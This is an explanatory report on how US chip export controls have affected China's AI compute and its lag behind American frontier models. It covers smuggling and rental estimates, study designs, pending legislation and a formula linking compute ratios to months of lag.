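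The rules also kept changing as each revision closed loopholes in the one before, so "the effect of export controls" can mean the effect of a leaky rule in 2022 or of a much stricter one later. The controls may also have made China's computing capacity harder to measure. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2022, before the controls, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the rules gave owners more reason to be secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. The paper's count of Chinese systems fell in 2021 and 2022 but recovered in 2024, so it concludes that the damage to its data was limited.

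### How big an effect would have to be

Epoch AI's lags varied from four to 14 months. Suppose their typical deviation from the mean, σ, is 2.5 months, and that three Chinese releases a year give independent readings of the lag. A researcher compares the average lag over the two years before a rule with the average over the two years after it, so each period has n = 6 readings. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

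σ × √(2/n) = 2.5 × √(2/6) ≈ 1.4 months

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 2.8 months, on either side of the estimate. If the policy added two months and the researcher measured exactly that, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 4.8 months. Because that range includes zero, the researcher could not rule out that the policy had no effect.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-month effect, the study would need about 25 readings in each period. At three readings a year, that means about eight years before the rule and eight after. With two-year periods, the study would be likely to detect only an effect of about four months or more. These figures are rough and probably optimistic, because they assume that nothing else changed between the periods.

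The scores are also noisy. The July Qwen3 model scored 145.3 points, with an interval of 141.9 to 148.4. At the frontier's recent pace of 1.3 points a month, that one model's score is uncertain by about two and a half months either way, which is more than the effect the researcher is looking for.

### Designs that could work

The simplest design compares the gap before and after a rule takes effect, preferably in points as well as months. It works best when the rule is sudden, strict and unexpected. The researcher should decide beforehand how long the effect should take to appear, then run the same test on dates when no rule changed. If the lag appears to jump just as often on those dates, the method is picking up noise.

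Comparing China with followers that can buy any chips they like removes some of the changes that affect everyone, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the Chinese lag) − (change in the unrestricted followers' lag)

If the Chinese lag stayed at seven months while the others' fell from seven to five, the estimate would be that the policy lengthened the lag by two months. Permanent differences between the groups, such as one being richer, cancel out. The method fails if the groups' lags would have diverged without the policy.

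European laboratories and American developers of open-weight models are a poor comparison group for Chinese laboratories, though they are the obvious one. France's Mistral scored 134.9 in May 2025 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 132.7 in April, both below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Meta had no trouble buying chips and still fell behind, so factors other than chips matter a good deal. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 139.6 in August, but OpenAI is the leader and chooses how capable a model to release openly. The groups also learn from each other. If controls slow DeepSeek, Mistral has fewer good Chinese papers and models to draw on, so its lag grows too and the estimated effect of the controls is too small.

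A third approach is to compare Chinese laboratories with one another. If foreign chips matter, a rule that cuts them off should do more harm to laboratories that depend on them than to laboratories that use Chinese chips. The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips abroad suits this approach unusually well, since it should affect companies that rent foreign machines and largely leave others alone. But companies that moved early to Chinese chips may differ in other ways, and Chinese developers build on each other's open models, so harm to one spreads to the rest.

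Researchers can also build the counterfactual from inputs. They estimate how many chips the policy kept out of China, how much effective compute that removed, and how many months a developer needs to make up the difference. This method needs no comparison country and can predict an effect that hasn't arrived yet. But each step relies on assumptions, and errors compound from one step to the next. The fairest test would be to publish the predicted lag in advance and compare it with the lag that follows.

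### What the published studies measured

Economists have used several of these designs to study export controls, mostly since 2024. They measured trade, company finances, research spending, patents and software use. None of them estimated the lag in months, though one conference paper comes close.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studies trade, the first step between export controls and a longer lag. It uses monthly export data from 2017 to 2024 and four waves of US controls, comparing controlled products sent to China with products and destinations the controls didn't cover. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, and the increase became visible after about eight months. The controls clearly changed what China bought and from whom, but the trade categories include many kinds of chip,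 so the 21% is not an estimate of lost AI compute.

Several studies follow Chinese firms on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations to which American companies may sell controlled goods only with a licence. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but didn't significantly affect the firms' solvency ratio, an indicator of whether they are likely to survive. Because the US government doesn't choose firms at random, the study estimated these effects by comparing listed firms with similar unlisted ones and using the differences in listing dates.

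Results on innovation conflict. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that lost collaboration caused much of it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listed firms raised their research spending relative to firm size, with little or no change in patents.

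*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) offers a good explanation for the higher intensity. In its data from 2015 to 2022, listed firms' research spending did not change significantly, but their assets shrank. A firm that spends 10 on research and has assets of 100 has an intensity of 10%. If its assets fall to 80 and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 12.5%.

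*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison group, but it studies a much older policy. In 2006 the US government drafted controls on 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. Firms that had imported the controlled goods raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%, relative to firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military usefulness and by whether China could buy them elsewhere. Research spending and patent applications also measure effort more than technological position, since a firm that has to reinvent what it used to buy can raise its research spending by half and still fall further behind.

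*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied ("forked") software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within five weeks of four US policy announcements. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The researchers inferred country from the time of day, but developers elsewhere in Asia keep similar hours. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which is mainly a subsidy law. The result suggests that Chinese interest in open AI software grew around these dates, but five weeks is far too short for a chip rule to affect a new model.

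Export controls could also shorten the lag by weakening the leader. Two studies examine the companies that sell chips and equipment:

- Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, along with revenue and jobs, while the targeted Chinese firms formed links with new Chinese suppliers.
- A study of thirty semiconductor firms, often summarised as showing that controls raised research spending and patenting, is CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher. The firms are American and allied suppliers, not Chinese rivals. Those affected by the 2022 controls increased research spending by 68% over two years, against 27% for the others. The patent figures, 21% against 12%, concern only the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, because patents filed after the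 2022 rules had not all appeared yet.

Schumacher points out that the firms hit by the 2022 controls were also the ones selling into the AI boom, which could explain their extra spending. His results are decent evidence that the controls did not cripple chip suppliers' research, but they don't show whether Chinese AI developers caught up faster or slower.

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a paper for an April 2026 academic conference, is the study closest to the question. It covers Nvidia chip restrictions and AI benchmark scores, and according to its summary, performance gains followed each phase of restrictions. But benchmark scores rose almost everywhere in these years, with or without restrictions, so those gains don't show whether Chinese scores rose more slowly than they would have without the restrictions.

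### What would count as a measured effect

A convincing study would meet these conditions:

- It measures the gap between the best models in months and in points, using the same tests before and after the rule, including private ones.
- It states how long the lag would have been without the policy and how it arrived at that figure, with a margin of error.
- It shows that the policy actually reduced the resource in question, such as the compute available to Chinese developers, after allowing for stockpiles, smuggling and substitutes.
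- The effect appears when the delay between chips and models says it should, and does not appear on dates without a rule change or among followers the policy left alone.
- The confidence interval excludes zero, and the result survives a switch to another reasonable capability index.

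## How much computing power the chip controls have denied China

By the end of 2025, the chip controls had probably denied China between 0.8 million and 3 million H100-equivalents of computing power. China physically held about 1.9 million at the time. The range is wide because smuggling, renting abroad, Chinese-made chips and Beijing's own buying policy all affect the total, and few reliable figures exist for any of them.

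### How a performance threshold works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

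The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test mattered because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, its best chip of 2020, scored just under 5,000, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made the H800 for China. It computed as fast as an H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

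In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and required a licence for every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also began to consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small, efficient chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence.

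The H20's score is only 15% of an H100's. But the H20 still had very fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one, so counting H20s in H100-equivalents understates their value to buyers.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips above the computing and data-exchange thresholds, and for advanced chipmaking tools | The H800, and any chip rented abroad |
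| October 2023 | Removed the data-exchange test and added performance density | The H20, and any chip rented abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | As before |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but never enforced it | As before |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
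| July 2025 | Said it would grant H20 licences | The H20, on paper |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 | The H200, on paper |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Small amounts of rented compute, or more with a licence |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the rule divided countries into allies that could buy chips freely, countries such as China that could buy almost none, and a large middle group that faced quotas and paperwork. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the delay left companies unsure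 which parts still applied.

DeepSeek's models of January 2025 ran well on the H20, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to order more. In April the Commerce Department banned sales without a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed itself in July, and in August President Trump defended the reversal by calling the H20 obsolete. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, which has about the same TPP as an H100 and more than six times that of the H20, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are better still. Brookings says the aim of allowing sales was to make Chinese companies dependent on American chips so that they would not bother to develop good ones of their own.

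Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the export rules. BIS repeated that view in 2014. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

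The new rule still regulates chip exports, requiring a licence if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 750 H100s or 300 of the newer B200s. The rule combines the totals for data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer across two linked buildings.

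Large training runs need far more than 750 chips. DeepSeek's final run for V3 used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have taken about five months on 750 chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

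### The ratio between American and Chinese compute

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay that uses Epoch AI's data, attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to the main American cloud companies. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China holds about 1.9 million, of which it bought or made 1.2 million legally and smuggled most of the rest. Counting chips by owner therefore gives a similar ratio of a little over eight to one, though uncertainty about smuggling alone could put it below six or above ten.

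Other methods give lower figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a count from customs records, which found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, a ratio of seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

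These counts can differ and all be correct. If an American cloud company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rents it to Alibaba, the chip is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data don't show who uses the chips, and that most frontier developers rent theirs. Use is the best basis for comparing what developers can train, but it is also the hardest to measure.

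ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count the computing power China uses, adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Its estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Compared with the same 16 million, that gives the United States an advantage of just under six to one, with a range of about three to one to nine to one.

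The compute gap between leading companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, presumably a large company such as Alibaba, since MiniMax and Z.ai are much further behind. The national ratio is larger partly because the American total is spread over more companies and also runs search engines, advertising and cloud services for other customers. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, so OpenAI alone ended 2025 with nearly as much as all of China.

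### Smuggling

Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle while they could buy the H800 legally. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but people in the industry told him that big H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Before inspections, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Reselling controlled chips isn't illegal within China.

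The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings 400. The listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS used evidence of this kind to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk later extended the estimate through 2025.

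The fullest estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first starts outside China, with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these came from two cases: servers that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted, and chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

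The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave an estimate of about 700,000. Combining the two approaches gave 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
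|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

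Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the smuggling cases, roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia is one of several routes, and this estimate is consistent with a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands.

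Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling in computers containing the chips, but maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

### Renting chips abroad

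Renting may matter as much as smuggling, but the estimates are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the American cloud companies' 16 million H100-equivalents, after allowing for what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is nearly five times everything China physically holds, so it is better read as a sign of how little the cloud companies disclose. The lower figure is about equal to Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk lists rented chips and Chinese-made chips as the two largest parts of its total.

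Brookings judges the reported use of overseas chips too small to show that China depends on them. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. This suggests that Moonshot doesn't have enough chips at home. Alibaba has also used overseas chips, which The New York Times reported were Nvidia chips operated for it by the company Speedmatrix in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

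The first signs of the November rule's effect come from companies that rent out chips. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres had begun sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. A drop that small could have other causes. The 90 days were still running in early December 2026, so the rule had barely begun to remove compute from anyone. How much it removes will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

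### Chinese-made chips

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. On paper, its main AI chip of 2025, the 910C, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, around four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H100 and a third as many as its B200. Huawei's larger problem is how few chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. By 2028 the share could fall to around 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

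Yet Huawei has become China's largest source of new AI compute, overtaking Nvidia after official Nvidia exports paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That ranking is based on rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Huawei can lead in China because Nvidia sells so little of its output there. Chinese labs have also been slow to switch to Huawei, and Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia.

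China's output is low largely because of export controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine circuits with older equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, says limits on manufacturing equipment are the reason Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale. SMIC nevertheless produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, which surprised many in Washington.

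Memory is the other limit on China's computing power. An AI chip sits idle much of the time because data hasn't arrived, and high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor, reduces that idle time. A few foreign companies dominate production of this memory, and the December 2024 rule cut China off from most of it.

Huawei proposes to get around the lithography problem by stacking circuits in layers instead of shrinking them, and forecasts that its chips will match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Even if the forecast proves right, it would not help laboratories that need chips in 2027.

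### Beijing's refusal to buy

Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has kept out many of the chips that Washington would allow in. When the Commerce Department agreed to license the H20 again, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Washington then approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold them any.

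Brookings infers several reasons. Beijing wants its own chip industry, and Chinese buyers who could get good American chips would buy fewer from Huawei. Beijing similarly kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic card payments for years, accepting worse service while its own network, UnionPay, grew. Chinese officials also seem to care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the very best model, and they believe their companies can work around the shortage. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, for example.

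The remaining reason is distrust, which makes it harder to separate the two governments' effects. The United States had allowed the H20, then banned it once a Chinese company had done well with it, and Beijing could expect the same with the H200. If that is why Beijing refused the H200, part of the computing power lost to its ban is a delayed effect of the American controls.

### How much of the shortage the controls caused

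One way to isolate the effect of the controls is to estimate what China could have bought with the same money without them. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s up to April 2025, which provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought about 720,000 at around $25,000 per H100, the price in several of the smuggling cases, or about 1 million at the lower price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, which involved newer chips. The threshold therefore denied those buyers 500,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents.

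Smuggled chips also cost more, about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The money that bought 660,000 H100-equivalents on the grey market would have bought 330,000 to 660,000 more from Nvidia. Adding this to the earlier loss gives a total of roughly 0.8 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out would-be buyers who gave up. A second estimate starts from China's market share. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations affected by the new rules had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. At that share, China would have acquired 4 million to 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, 2 million to 3 million more than it has. This is probably too high, because American cloud companies increased their spending so steeply after 2023 that China's share would have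 fallen even without the controls.

Nvidia was selling nearly everything it could make in these years, so most chips that China didn't get went to someone else, often an American company. Moving the denied chips back from the American side to the Chinese one gives a rough idea of the ratio without controls:

| | China (millions of H100-equivalents) | American cloud companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
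| Observed, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 16 | 8 to 1 |
| Same Chinese spending, no controls | 2.7–3.4 | 14.5–15.2 | 4–6 to 1 |
| Same Chinese market share as in 2023, no controls | 4–5 | 13–14 | About 3 to 1 |

By these estimates, the United States would have had three to six times China's compute even without the controls, because its companies have more money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and American cloud companies can pay for data centres out of far larger profits. The controls perhaps doubled the ratio, or somewhat more. The table leaves out chips rented abroad, which made up for some of what Chinese companies had lost. It also treats every Huawei chip as one China would have had anyway, although Huawei would have sold fewer if Nvidia had been free to compete.

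Until 2026, Beijing's own refusal of American chips accounted for little of China's shortfall in computing power. China had been buying H20s at a rate of roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents a year, so refusing them in the last months of 2025 reduced its supply by well under 100,000. Refusing the H200 has a larger effect. If Chinese companies had spent as much on the H200 as they used to spend on the H20, about $14 billion a year, they would have received over half a million H100-equivalents a year, more than twice what they got from the H20. That is an upper estimate, because Washington approved only ten buyers and could have limited the quantity.

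In 2026, Washington is responsible for China's missing Blackwells, but Beijing is responsible for its missing H200s. A researcher who compares Chinese compute before and after a change in the American rules would wrongly attribute both losses to the United States.

### Congress in December 2026

In early December 2026 Congress was close to writing stricter chip controls into law but had not yet passed them. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures might go into the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed a slate of such bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose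 approval the plan needed. Congress dropped a similar measure from the previous year's bill after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Commerce Department already blocks Blackwell sales, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H20 and H200. The bill also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

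The other two bills would do more to restrict the ways China gets compute now. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, to curb the smuggling that supplies perhaps a third of China's compute. Nvidia has already said it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened its rules on servicing machines already in China, so ASML would need American permission to repair restricted tools there but would not be banned from doing so.

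## How much a shortage of computing power lengthens the lag

If the chip controls roughly doubled the American advantage in compute, they probably added about three to five months to China's lag. This estimate comes from a simple formula because nobody has observed the effect directly. Other reasonable inputs give estimates of one to seven months.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose a model's capability depends only on the effective compute behind it. The leader's effective compute multiplies by G every year, and the follower always has 1/k as much as the leader. The follower is then level with the leader of L months ago, when the leader's effective compute was also 1/k of what it is now. Over L months the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G^(L/12), so G^(L/12) = k. Taking logarithms gives

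L = 12 × ln k / ln G

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and the leader improves only through better methods, sixfold a year, the lag is 12 × 2.30 / 1.79, or about 15 months. If the leader also quadruples its chips every year, G is 24 and the lag is about nine months, because a faster leader covers the same tenfold gap in less time. The lags below are illustrative and in months.

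| Leader's advantage in effective compute (k) | Better methods only (G = 6) | Better methods and more chips (G = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 11.3 |

Doubling the compute ratio k adds 4.6 months to the lag at G = 6 and 2.6 months at G = 24, whether the follower started out two times behind or ten. For a given G, the number of months a policy adds therefore depends only on the factor by which it changed k. American cloud companies hold about eight times as much compute as China, and without the controls they would have held three to six times as much. The controls therefore multiplied k by between 1.3 and 2.7, which adds one to four months at G = 24 and two to seven at G = 6.

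The formula assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods as soon as the leader has them. If it learns them six months late, the lag at G = 24 grows by another 3.4 months. The formula also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's chips quadruple every year while the follower's triple, the lag lengthens by about a month each year.

### Where the growth rates come from

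The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. It models capability as

C = s × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, s is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate s, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same gain from compute alone would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much.

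The uncertainty is large. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues trust the third least but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is one to 50 times a year. If chips did not grow, a tenfold shortage would mean a lag of 20 months with fourfold gains and nine months with twentyfold gains. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better training method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be false.

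The fourfold yearly growth in chips matches Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, whose stock grew about sixteenfold between 2023 and 2025. As a rough check, Ho and colleagues' figures show frontier capability rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, of which better methods explain 0.30. The remaining 0.25 would take a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, which puts G at about 26.

"Methods" here includes data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", something of a misnomer. A follower can gain efficiency by buying good data as well as having good ideas.

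Some estimates are much higher. An older study found threefold efficiency gains a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and mostly looked at pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later training stages. It tracked the models that reached each capability with the least compute, and found that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, or tenfold every seven to ten months.

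That range is probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers train newer models more heavily towards the benchmarks, and that benchmark questions leak into training data over time. The post's author agreed that these were important limitations.

### Checking the formula against the measured lag

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That ratio implies a lag of five to eight months, close to the measured range of four to eight. The match is only weak support, because the growth rates are so uncertain that many other ratios could fit too.

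Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together, so for Z.ai alone k is well above ten and the formula predicts a lag of at least nine months. But in CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to an effective ratio of 4.9 at G = 24 or 2.4 at G = 6, so Z.ai must have made up the rest of the compute gap, a factor of at least two to four, by other means. It could have built on DeepSeek's open models, bought data, copied methods or trained on a stronger model's answers.

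These other means shorten the lag without cancelling the effect of the controls. If they cut every ratio by a factor of four, a ratio of eight with controls becomes two, and a ratio of four without controls becomes one. At G = 24, the lag is then 2.6 months with controls and zero without them, the same difference as if the follower had not used the other means. The controls would add less only if they had led the follower to use those means.

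The formula may also explain why the lag shrank while the controls tightened. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. With s at 0.168, a tenfold compute shortage lowers capability by 0.39 units. The frontier took about 13 months to cover that distance before the change and seven months after it, so the lag could have halved while the compute gap stayed the same. The 14-month wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 ended in May 2024, and later lags have mostly been much shorter.

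Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap stayed about the same, but it could compare only the compute used in training runs because it lacks data on most companies' total compute budgets. It also says the largest runs didn't always produce the best models, with xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as likely examples.

### Frontier models that needed little training compute

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because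 the statement covers only "most" of the models.

China has more than enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If H100s work at 30% of their rated speed, the run needs about 43,000 of them for three months, roughly 2% of what China physically holds. The same run would take 14 years on the equivalent of 750 H100s, the most computing power that an overseas data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

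Limiting China's chip supply may still slow its AI research, even if training a frontier model takes so few chips. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on Kaplan's article, says he expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ operations. For a similar reason, backslashN concluded that monitoring large computing clusters may be a pointless way to slow AI. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it.

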